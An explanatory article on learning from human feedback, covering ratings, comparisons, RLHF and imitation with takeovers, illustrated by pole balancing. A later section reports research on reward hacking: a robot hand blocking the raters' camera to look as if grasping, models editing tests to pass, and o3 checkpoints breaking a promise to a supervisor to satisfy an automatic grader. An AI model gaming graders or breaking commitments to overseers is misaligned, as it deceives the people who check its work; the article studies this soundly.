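# Human feedback in machine learning, and when human and machine strategies match

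## What human feedback and matching strategies mean

Human feedback, in machine learning, is any signal from a person that changes what a machine learns. It can be a rating, a comparison, a demonstration, a correction or a takeover of the controls. Engineers use it when a goal is easier to recognise than to write as a formula, or when learning by trial and error would take too many trials. People also work alongside machines in cars and cockpits, where it matters whether they approach the task in the same way.

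Pole balancing is a standard small problem in machine learning. A pole is hinged upright on a cart that runs along a track. At each step the learner pushes the cart left or right, and the attempt ends when the pole leans too far. A person can give feedback by scoring what the cart just did, choosing the better of two attempts, steering the cart to demonstrate, or letting the learner run and taking over when the pole starts to fall.

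Knox, Taylor and Stone compared scoring and steering with 16 undergraduates in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*. To score, students pressed one key to reward the cart and another to punish it; to steer, they drove it themselves and the software learned to imitate them. Carts that learned from steering balanced longer, but the gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared only the results from each student's second method. Scoring also improved after the researchers told students to press the keys more often. Fourteen of the 16 students had started with scoring, so the comparison is lopsided, and the researchers declined to call either method superior.

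The same cart supplies the basic vocabulary. Its state, *s*, is the situation at one moment: where the cart is, how fast it is moving, how far the pole leans and how quickly it is tipping. A policy is the rule by which a person or machine picks an action, *a*, in each state. A reward is a number that tells the learner how good an outcome was. In the version that Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, used, the cart earns +1 for every step that keeps the pole within a set range of vertical. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to gain as much reward as possible over time. The action value, Q(*s*, *a*), is the total future reward that the learner can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*:

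Q(*s*, *a*) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ is the reward for the step after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An action's reward and its value can differ greatly. Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right. Pushing the cart right brings it back under the pole, and pushing it left makes the lean worse, but either way the pole is still up one step later and the reward is +1. If the pole falls ten steps after the left push but two hundred steps after the right push, the action values (with γ set to 1) are about 10 and 200. A person watching would punish the left push at once, because people judge an action by what they expect it to lead to. For this reason, Knox and Stone argue that a human score is more like an action value, with some noise and a short delay, than a reward.

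Imitation learning learns a policy from examples of what a person did, without using scores. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, copies the person's action in each recorded situation. The software that learned from the students' steering used behaviour cloning. In a new state, it looked up the most similar recorded states and chose its action from what the student had done there.

### The feedback loop

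All these kinds of teaching run in a loop in which the cart acts under its current policy, the person observes and responds, and software turns the response into training data. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, divide this conversion into two tasks. The software has to link the response to a target, which is the stretch of behaviour the response is about, and give that target a value. With a key press, the value is easy to determine, but the target is harder because the press comes a moment after the push that prompted it, and the cart may have pushed again by then. With a spoken remark, both the target and the value need interpretation; a simple program might reduce the remark to −1, 0 or +1.

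The learner then uses the data to change its policy. Often it trains a reward model, which estimates what the person would approve of, and searches for a policy that scores well. It can also use demonstrations to change the policy directly. The cart then acts again, and the person responds to the new policy.

That last step makes teaching different from labelling a fixed set of examples. Early in training, the cart drops the pole almost at once, so the person sees little except falls. Later, it keeps the pole up but drifts towards the end of the track, which calls for comments the person had no reason to make before. Demonstrations alone miss much of this. According to *Physical AI* (2026), complete and successful demonstrations cover a robot's normal behaviour, but a robot acting by itself runs into situations that its own policy creates.

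Knox and Stone want the learner to respond quickly and visibly to feedback, so that the trainer can learn how to teach it. But they also want its behaviour to be steady, because a learner that keeps changing is hard to judge. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have given less attention to whether people can tell that their feedback improved the policy than to how machines learn from people.

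The phrase "human in the loop" covers both human feedback during training and human input during operation, which have different effects. Suppose a person takes over the controls of a cart balancing a pole, keeps the pole from falling, and hands control back. If nobody records the episode, the policy doesn't change, and the cart will make the same mistake again. If the software trains on the recording, the intervention becomes feedback. Some recent robots combine the two. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes a system in which a person takes over from a working robot when needed, training runs at the same time, and the robot receives updated policies between episodes.

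Information can also flow from machine to person. Michie and Michie (1998), in *Simulator-mediated acquisition of a dynamic control skill*, studied machine coaching for people learning to balance a pole on a cart, and held that a real-time coach must advise on what to do next, what to watch for and what went wrong. *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing* (2024) makes such advice one phase of a two-way arrangement, in which the person balances a simulated pendulum first alone and then with on-screen arrows that suggest corrections. Chambers and Michie (1969), in *Man-Machine Co-operation on a Learning Task*, already expected people and machines to build strategies together, each contributing what the other could not easily provide.

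### Kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers published between 2008 and 2024 and sorted the feedback in them along nine dimensions. The examples in the right-hand column apply their scheme to the pole.

| Dimension | Options | With the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | Scoring a push; steering the cart; "stay near the middle"; an involuntary wince |
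| Expression | Explicit, implicit | A key press; a tone of voice |
| Engagement | Proactive, reactive | An unprompted comment; an answer to a query |
| Target relation | Absolute, relative | One attempt by itself; one attempt against another |
| Content level | Instance, feature, meta | This push; cart speed in general; "I can't see small tilts" |
| Target actuality | Observed, hypothetical | What the cart did; what it might have done |
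| Temporal granularity | Step, segment, episode, entire behaviour | Anything from one push to the cart's general style |
| Choice set size | Binary, discrete, infinite | Good or bad; a mark out of five; any position of the stick |
| Exclusivity | Single, mixed | The person's signal alone; the signal plus +1 per step |

In this scheme, a score is an absolute evaluation and a choice between two attempts is a relative one. A demonstration is a standalone instruction, while a correction is an instruction that starts from something the machine did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a correction as a change Δξ to a stretch of behaviour ξ such that the person prefers ξ + Δξ to ξ.

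A takeover doesn't fit neatly into a single row because it can yield two kinds of training data. The decision to intervene is a binary signal that something was going wrong, and what the person then does with the stick is an example of something better. Takeovers also raise the question of how to interpret silence. Knox and colleagues told their students that giving no feedback marked the cart's recent behaviour as neutral. Metz and colleagues point out that a system can also treat silence as agreement. Silence may mean neither if the person only looked away for a second.

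The choice among these forms is largely a trade-off between effort and information. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes good-or-bad ratings as quick and undemanding for someone working with a robot, but each rating carries little information, so the robot needs many of them. Demonstrations carry far more information but require a teacher who can do the task. *CueLearner* (2025) tries a middle course, in which the teacher picks from a short menu of hints for improving an action and doesn't need to know the best action. Metz and colleagues propose judging feedback by effort, information and five other qualities: expressiveness, definiteness, precision, freedom from bias and independence from context.

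### Three kinds of match

A strategy is the recognisable way a policy solves a task. When people say that a machine balances a pole "like a human", they may mean that it gets the same result, makes the same movements, or makes them for the same reasons.

Different strategies can produce similar results. In *Human control of an inverted pendulum*, Loram, Lakie and colleagues (2010) gave eleven adults a joystick to balance a virtual pendulum that toppled about as fast as a standing person would. The participants kept it up either by keeping a hand on the stick continuously or by tapping it gently, and they settled on about two taps a second. When the gowas to keep the pendulum centred, it strayed by 2.4 mm on average with taps and 3.3 mm with continuous contact. An observer who saw only whether the pendulum stayed up could not have told which method a participant was using.

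People also divide in this way without instruction. Asai, Tateyama and Nomura (2013), in *Learning an Intermittent Control Strategy for Postural Balancing*, had eleven young men balance a virtual pendulum with their ankle muscles. A third of them learned to stiffen the opposing muscles together, a form of continuous control. Most of the others relaxed both muscles at well-chosen moments and used less energy. A machine that matched one group would not have matched the other, so it is often more useful to compare a machine with a particular person than with "the human strategy".

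Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, met the same problem in a flight simulator. A pilot can hold altitude by adjusting the throttle or by making regular small movements of the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up and down. They therefore built a separate autopilot from each of their three pilots' records, which held about 90,000 logged events in all.

Those autopilots also show that a machine's actions can match a person's when its reasons do not. A machine's reasons can only mean the information and the objective its actions depend on. The autopilots consisted of rules linking a situation to a control movement, with no representation of what the movement was for. In familiar conditions they flew well, and more smoothly than the people they copied, because the learning program had removed the pilots' slips and inconsistencies. In situations outside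 the recorded flights, they could fail completely. In the pole-balancing task, a person may tap the cart to the right because the pole is leaning, or because the left end of the track is close. A copy that has linked the tap only to the lean will agree with the person until the cart nears the end of the track.

Shared reasons also don't guarantee shared actions. Two people who watch the same cues and want the same thing will still move differently if one has slower reactions. Research on air traffic control uses the term "strategic conformance" for the degree to which a machine's solution and the reasoning behind it match those of the individual operator.

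### Measuring a match

For continuous movement, the usual measure is error in predicting the person's next action. Researchers give a model the situations that a person faced, then take the square root of the average squared difference between its predicted stick movements and the real ones. *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (Mannan, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 0.013 for a network trained on human balancing and 0.803 for a reinforcement learner that balanced well with long, continuous deflections. Assistants of the second type helped people more, but people trusted them less.

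A model can have a low error and still match a person's strategy poorly. If a person taps the stick twice a second and each tap lasts a tenth of a second, the stick is at rest 80% of the time, so a model that always predicts "no movement" is right 80% of the time. That model would drop the pole. A model that makes every tap correctly but a tenth of a second late has twice the squared error, because it misses each real tap and adds one where there was none.

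Researchers can compare choices and judgements by counting disagreements. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) reports that labels from a simulated judge differed from human labels 30% of the time in a navigation task. Some of the disagreement came from randomness on both sides, and some from different standards. The simulated judge rejected paths that came close to a target area without entering it, while people often accepted them. The skills that the machine learned from the two sets of labels still looked comparable. A raw count gives a harmless disagreement the same weight as one that causes the task to fail, and it means little without knowing how often two people, or one person on two different days, would disagree.

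When the machine is an adviser, the natural measure is how often the person accepts its advice. This is easy to record in real operation, but similarity between their strategies is only one possible reason for accepting it. People can accept an unfamiliar suggestion because it looks better than their own plan or because they have no time to think, and they can reject a suggestion identical to their plan because they distrust its source. Acceptance is also little evidence of why the person and the machine choose as they do, and the same is true of the other two measures when all the situations are familiar. To find out whether the cart and the person respond to the same things, an experimenter has to change the situation, for instance by starting the cart near the end of the track, and see whether they still agree.

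A recurring question in this subject is how closely a machine's strategy needs to match a person's, and for what purpose. A controller that only has to keep a pole upright on a cart does not need to act like a person. If it also advises a person, its suggestions have to be ones the person can carry out in time. A backup meant to catch the person's mistakes could be more useful if it does not make the same ones.

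## Learning from ratings and comparisons

When a person watching the cart presses the "good" key, the software receives a number, and a programmer has to decide what that number means. If the programmer simply adds it to the task's own reward and has the learner maximise the total, the learner can get stuck in a loop. For example, if the person praises every step towards a goal but forgets to punish the steps away from it, the learner can collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, found such loops in a small version of the arcade game Frogger and had to reduce the value of each rating to avoid them.

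*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sorts methods by where feedback enters the learner. Feedback can change the reward, the action values, the policy or only the final choice of action. Each method also assumes something about what people mean when they rate. The best-known methods treat a rating as something to predict, as evidence about which action is right, or as a comment on whether the learner is improving.

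### Predicting the rating

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A TAMER learner builds a model, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), that predicts the rating a person would give to action *a* in state *s*, and then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. When the person gives a rating *h*, the software adjusts the model to reduce the error, *h* − Ĥ(*s*, *a*). If no rating arrives, the model stays the same, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied.

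The learner does not add up future ratings, because the trainer already considers each action's later effects when rating it. The learner therefore avoids the usual problem of working out which earlier action led to a delayed reward.

Trainers take time to react, so TAMER spreads each rating over the recent steps according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. Suppose the learner acts every 0.15 seconds and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. A step that ends just as the person presses the key gets no credit, because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

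Nine people trained TAMER learners to play Tetris, and nineteen trained them on Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock between two hills to gather enough speed to climb out. The trainers knew nothing about the algorithm. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers got their learners to clear about 66 lines a game by the third game. Programs that learned from the game's score alone had barely improved by then, but the best of them went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. On Mountain Car, TAMER did better than a well-tuned reinforcement learner for about the first five attempts, and about as well after that. In both tasks, human training sped up early learning but did not improve final performance.

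### Ratings as evidence

Griffith and colleagues proposed policy shaping, which treats a rating as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action just taken. Its central quantity is the rater's consistency, *C*, the probability that a label is correct.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an action is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone rates it, and then receives *m* approvals and *n* disapprovals. If the action is right, the probability of those ratings is proportional to *C*ᵐ(1 − *C*)ⁿ. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to *C*ⁿ(1 − *C*)ᵐ. Dividing the first quantity by the sum of the two, and cancelling what they share, leaves

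P(right) = *C*ᵈ / (*C*ᵈ + (1 − *C*)ᵈ), where *d* = *m* − *n*.

Only the difference *d* between approvals and disapprovals matters, so five approvals and three disapprovals count the same as two approvals alone. With *d* = 2 and *C* = 0.8, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. With *C* = 0.5, it is 0.5 regardless of the number of ratings. With *C* = 0.4, it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31, so two approvals are evidence that the action is wrong.

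| Consistency, *C* | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Ratings taken at face value therefore help only if *C* is above 0.5, and they help very slowly when *C* is just above 0.5. Each rating from a rater with *C* = 0.8 adds 0.6 to the expected *d* of a right action, so three or four ratings are usually enough to reach 94% confidence. With *C* = 0.55, each rating adds only 0.1, and the action needs a lead of 14 approvals to reach the same confidence, which takes about 140 ratings.

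If *C* is below 0.5, the ratings are still useful as long as the software uses the correct value of *C*. Suppose a rater with *C* = 0.4 judges a right action ten times and gives the expected four approvals and six disapprovals. Software that uses *C* = 0.8 calculates a 6% chance that the action is right, while software that uses the true value calculates 69%.

Policy shaping combines the ratings with the learner's own experience of the task by multiplying probabilities. If the cart can be pushed left or right, and its experience gives left a 30% chance of being the correct action while the ratings give it 94%, the products are 0.28 for left and 0.04 for right. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives left an 87% chance. The ratings gain influence as they accumulate, and the programmer doesn't have to decide how many points a "good" is worth.

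Griffith and colleagues tested this on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program to supply the ratings so they could control how often it gave them and how often it was right. With a perfect rating after every move, policy shaping raised the total reward in Frogger by 45% of the maximum possible, compared with 11% when they added the same ratings to the game's reward. With ratings on half the moves and *C* = 0.8, policy shaping did better in Frogger (22% against 5%) but not in Pac-Man (13% against 17%). When the true value of *C* was 0.8, assuming 0.55 wasted the feedback, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games. The researchers warn, though, that overestimating *C* can lock in a bad policy when ratings are rare.

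A simulated rater makes mistakes at random, as the formula requires, but people often don't. Someone who wrongly thinks that the cart should never go near the end of the track will keep punishing the same good move, and each punishment will strengthen the error in the software's estimate. *C* is an average over occasions, so it doesn't distinguish a careless rater from one who holds a mistaken belief. Still, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that Cederborg and colleagues validated policy shaping with human trainers in 2015.

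### Rating the improvement

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that an action deserves the same rating whatever the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's ratings do depend on the learner's usual behavior.

Researchers asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. Participants rated every step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, coded as −50, to praise and treats, coded as +50. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed an example. The dog was actually following a script, and for two rounds it behaved as described: a bad dog walked through the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest safe path.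 In the third round, every dog took the detour.

The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that last round, which was identical for everyone. People with a bad dog gave it +9.8 on average, people with an alright dog −18.3, and people with a good dog −10.8. People mildly praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was a relapse or a failure to progress. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant, so the evidence supports only a difference between improving and not improving, and it comes from one step of one simple task. When Knox and Stone designed TAMER, they had remarked that trainers probably raise their standards as the learner gets better, so they chose a model that could keep adjusting.

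MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such ratings resemble a quantity called the advantage:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Here V(*s*) is the average action value in state *s*, weighted by how often the learner currently picks each action. In the earlier example of the leaning pole, a left push was worth about 10 steps and a right push about 200. Suppose there is also a weak right push worth 100. Its advantage is +90 when the learner nearly always pushes left, because V is then about 10, but it falls to −100 once the learner nearly always makes the full right push and V rises to about 200. The advantage of the full push shrinks towards zero as it becomes routine, just as people stop praising what they have come to expect.

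COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses each rating directly to change the policy. A positive rating makes the recent action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the ratings equal the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. People can only approximate the advantage, because they have to guess the learner's policy from its behavior.

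TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer's praise tapers off. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using a burst of rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot trained with TAMER saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove forward. TAMER had predicted a large rating for staying, so a single small reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

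Using COACH, the trainer taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, including two built up from simpler ones. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simple behaviours. The trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that COACH supports and TAMER does not, so the comparison illustrates the mechanism better than it measures how much ordinary users would gain.

### Differences between raters

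People also disagree about what deserves credit. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues studied this in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), using the card game Set. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill, and three cards form a set if each of these features is either the same on all three or different on all three. Thirty-six people watched a robot pick three cards at a time from boards that each contained one set, and rated every attempt from 1 to 10. The robot's choices followed a script, so everyone rated the same failures.

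Almost everyone gave a correct answer full marks. For wrong answers, nine people gave partial credit only for picking cards that belonged to the solution, seven only for picking cards that satisfied the rules on some features, and 20 for both. Suppose the robot picks two of the three correct cards but breaks the rules on all four features, and later picks none of the correct cards but satisfies the rules on three features. People who credit only correct cards would call this a decline, and people who credit only satisfied rules would call it progress, even though both groups are consistent and want the robot to find the set.

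To see whether the difference mattered, Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's ratings, used it to score ten million simulated attempts on smaller boards, and trained a separate neural network on each formula's scores. The networks found the correct set on between 3.2% and 100% of new boards, averaging 62.9%, compared with 1.8% for guessing. Formulas from people who knew more about machine learning, or had played Set before, were not significantly better, although 36 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

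Any formula that rewards both kinds of partial success gives its highest score to the right answer, so the failures did not come from rewarding the wrong goal. They may have occurred because a network can check the rules by looking at the three chosen cards, but has to find the solution before it can count how many of those cards are in it. Policy shaping's *C* would not reflect this problem, because these raters could tell right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings differed in how easily they let a learner get from a poor answer to a good one.

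In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested a larger group on faster tasks. Fifty people with no training in the tasks or the algorithm rated a learner continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale. The software shifted the ratings by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the game's own reward. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict each person's ratings. After ten minutes the person stopped, and this network supplied the ratings for another ten.

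GUIDE raised the success rate by up to 30% over the same learner without human feedback. The gains came in two maze games, in which the learner had to find a treasure or catch an opponent and earned a positive reward only on success. Human feedback made little difference in a bowling game that gave points after every roll, so ratings helped most when the game's own rewards gave little guidance on how to improve. In the treasure game, after two minutes of feedback, the learner explored the maze faster than one trained without it, but the unaided learner eventually caught up. The learner did better still when the researchers replaced the people with a hand-written reward for exploring and approaching the target, so human feedback is most valuable when nobody can write such a reward.

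Of the 50 trainers, the 15 who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests produced better learners on average. Tests of mental rotation and fitting shapes together were the best predictors. GUIDE does not correct for these differences. Its network imitates each person's ratings and can repeat a poor rater's habits in the second ten minutes.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Asking people which of two attempts is better avoids some disagreements about scale. A strict rater may give a decent attempt 4 and a generous rater may give it 7, but when they compare it with another attempt, both may still prefer the same one. Comparisons don't remove disagreements about priorities. In the example above, the two groups of Set players would choose opposite attempts.

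The standard way to turn choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each attempt a total reward, R, and assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose the reward model gives a steady pole-balancing attempt, A, a total reward of 2 and a wobbly one, B, a total reward of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73. If the person chooses A, training raises A's reward and lowers B's in proportion to the prediction error, 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. With a step size of 1, the rewards become 2.27 and 0.73, and the predicted probability rises to 0.82. If the person chooses B, the error is 0.73, the rewards become 1.27 and 1.73, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A falls to 0.39. Repeating these adjustments over many pairs produces a reward that an ordinary reinforcement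 learner can maximise.

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two attempts' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore show which attempt is better, but not whether either is good. Policy shaping treats a rater as equally reliable about every action, whereas under Bradley–Terry people choose at random between equally good attempts and become more reliable as the gap widens. When the gap is 3, they choose the better attempt 95% of the time.

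Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this approach to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from simulated robots and Atari games and chose the better one. A network learned a reward from their choices, the learner trained to increase that reward, and people then compared clips of its new behaviour. The researchers had no ready-made reward for a backflip, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Later researchers applied preference learning to problems as varied as aircraft handling and writing.

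*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study in which people rated individual clips of simulated robots. For some tasks, the researchers limited clips to 200 steps. Clips of 50 steps were too short for people to judge the behaviour, while much longer clips make it harder for the software to infer which part led to the rating.

### From human preferences to automatic graders

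With language models, people compare answers to the same prompt instead of clips. Ouyang and colleagues described the standard method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They first trained a model on answers that people had written, then had people rank between four and nine of its answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that had been trained only to predict text.

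Laboratories now combine reward models with programs that check answers automatically. A program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, and it can do so millions of times. Developers call training on the results of these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the final stage of training its R1 model, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used fixed rules to score mathematics, coding and logic, and reward models based on human preferences to score more open-ended requests, according to its 2025 report. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 laboratories were training models extensively on coding and continuing a massive expansion of reinforcement learning.

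Automatic grading removes fatigue and differences between raters, but only for qualities that a program can check. Code that passes its tests may still be unreadable, or may pass because the model altered the tests. People also have to write the tests, so they use their judgement once, at the start, instead of on every answer.

### Learning to please the grader

All these methods train a learner on someone's approval, which does not always match success at the task. In an example that OpenAI published with the 2017 preference work, people watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and judged its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This happened even though the raters were sincere and the software processed their ratings correctly.

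Such failures are easy to spot when someone looks from another angle. It is harder to spot a model that does the right thing only because its grader rewards it, and would do something else if the grader rewarded that instead. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking and looked for a way to measure it.

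The researchers changed what a model had learned about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the automatic grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, never how a model behaved, so neither copy had an example to imitate. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

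They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 language model saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

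The researchers found a similar trend in choices with no moral weight, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed relatively little over training. This makes it less likely that the increase came simply from later versions absorbing the documents better.

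They also tested a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after Redwood Research trained it on coding tasks where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the model's average shift towards the grader's preference on one question of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training. The documents never mentioned cheating, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to cheat by editing tests.

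The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from models that had not gone through pre-release safety training. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because both drew attention to honesty, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either figure alone. The graders were automatic, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a model trained only on human ratings would do the same. But a model has the same incentive whenever a rater's approval determines its reward.

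### Modelling the rater and varying the rater

One response is to model the person better. TAMER's allowance for reaction time, COACH's for rising standards and policy shaping's *C* are all partial models of a rater. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) extends policy shaping by estimating a separate *C* for each trainer. In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, this clearly outperformed both learning without feedback and assuming a *C* of 0.8 for every trainer. Once the software had estimated each trainer's *C*, a trainer who was always wrong was as useful as one who was always right.

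The ratings alone can't show whether the raters are usually right. If the raters had every label backwards, so that *C*, the probability that a label is correct, became 1 − *C*, the same ratings would fit the opposite actions equally well. In Pac-Man, the game's score can settle the question. An open-ended request to a language model may have no such score, and agreement among raters is a weak substitute if they share a misconception.

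A more accurate model of the rater can also make reward-seeking worse. Software that separates a person's mistakes from their aims can use the model to serve those aims, but a learner that predicts approval, mistakes included, can use it to get approval without doing the task. Estimating *C* would not have helped with the robot hand, because the raters were consistently wrong about a particular kind of scene.

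Changing the rater addresses that case better. A second camera would have exposed the hand, and a person who reads the code can catch a model that has edited its tests. Any single trick is less likely to work when raters have different blind spots. Højmark and colleagues nevertheless doubt that more varied training is enough. A model can score well under almost any grader by working out what that grader wants and supplying it. If it does this well, it will score as highly as a model that follows its developers' intentions, so training will not favour the model that follows them. Variety may therefore remove narrow tricks while leaving the general habit of satisfying the grader in place, or even strengthening it.

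The researchers therefore suggest repeating their measurement during training, so that developers can treat a sudden rise in sensitivity to the grader as a warning that the grader is rewarding something unintended. Nobody has yet shown that this works. The measurement also depends on models believing the planted documents, and the researchers are unsure whether more capable models will.

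## Learning from takeovers and corrections

A takeover shows the learner how to recover from its own mistake. Recordings of skilled performance contain few such recoveries, which is the main reason behaviour cloning often fails.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a skilled person balances the pole for an hour and never lets it lean more than three degrees. A learner that copies a recording of that hour almost perfectly will still sometimes push slightly late. The pole leans four degrees, then six, and the recording has no examples of what to do at those angles. The learner's next push is close to a guess, so the lean grows and the pole falls.

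Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained programs to play two video games by imitation. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a program learned to steer from the screen image by copying a person's driving on a track that floats in space. More recorded laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the learner copied a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often walked right up to an obstacle and got stuck there.

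The damage has a known upper limit. Suppose the copy chooses a different action from the expert with probability *e* in the situations that the expert visits, the task lasts *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

extra cost of the copy ≤ *eT*²

One factor of *T* appears because the copy has *T* chances to make its first error, and the other because that error can spoil up to *T* steps. With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the limit is 10. If the first error ruins every step from then on, the expected extra cost is about 4.9, roughly half the limit, because an error halfway through can spoil only the remaining half of the steps.

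Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to collect the missing examples. The expert first performs the task and the learner copies the recording. Then the learner acts, and for each situation it reaches, the expert provides a label, which is the action the expert would have taken. The software adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats the process.

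The limit for a policy trained on its own situations depends on *u*, the most that a single error can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Compare a run in which the expert takes over after 30 steps with one in which the expert takes over after 31. They differ only if the learner errs on step 31, which happens with probability *e* and costs at most *u*. Adding up one such comparison for each step gives

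extra cost of the policy ≤ *ueT*

With *u* = 5 and the same *e* and *T* as before, the limit is 0.5, compared with 10 for copying. Doubling the task's length raises the limit for copying to 40 and DAgger's only to 1. DAgger's full guarantee requires enough rounds of training and adds a constant that does not grow with *T*.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because *e* is the error rate in the expert's situations in the first formula, but in the learner's own situations in the second, which are more varied and harder to get right. *u* is also small only if the expert can recover quickly. If the expert cannot recover from an error, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the two limits are the same. DAgger worked well on the floating track, where the game put a fallen kart back in the middle. After five rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each, the kart almost never fell, and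 after 15 it never did.

### Letting the person choose the moment

Labelling is easy for a planning program but hard for a person. In DAgger's simplest form, the expert's actions have no effect after the first round, so a human expert has to steer a vehicle that does not respond. People steer by watching what their last movement did, and Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (*HG-DAgger*, 2018) argue that without this response the labels get worse. In a common variant, a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether the vehicle carries out the person's action or the learner's. This can feel to the person like a delay in the controls. People tend to overcorrect when they sense they have lost some control, and the learner then copies the overcorrections. On a real road, the person labelling also has to sit in a car driven by a half-trained policy.

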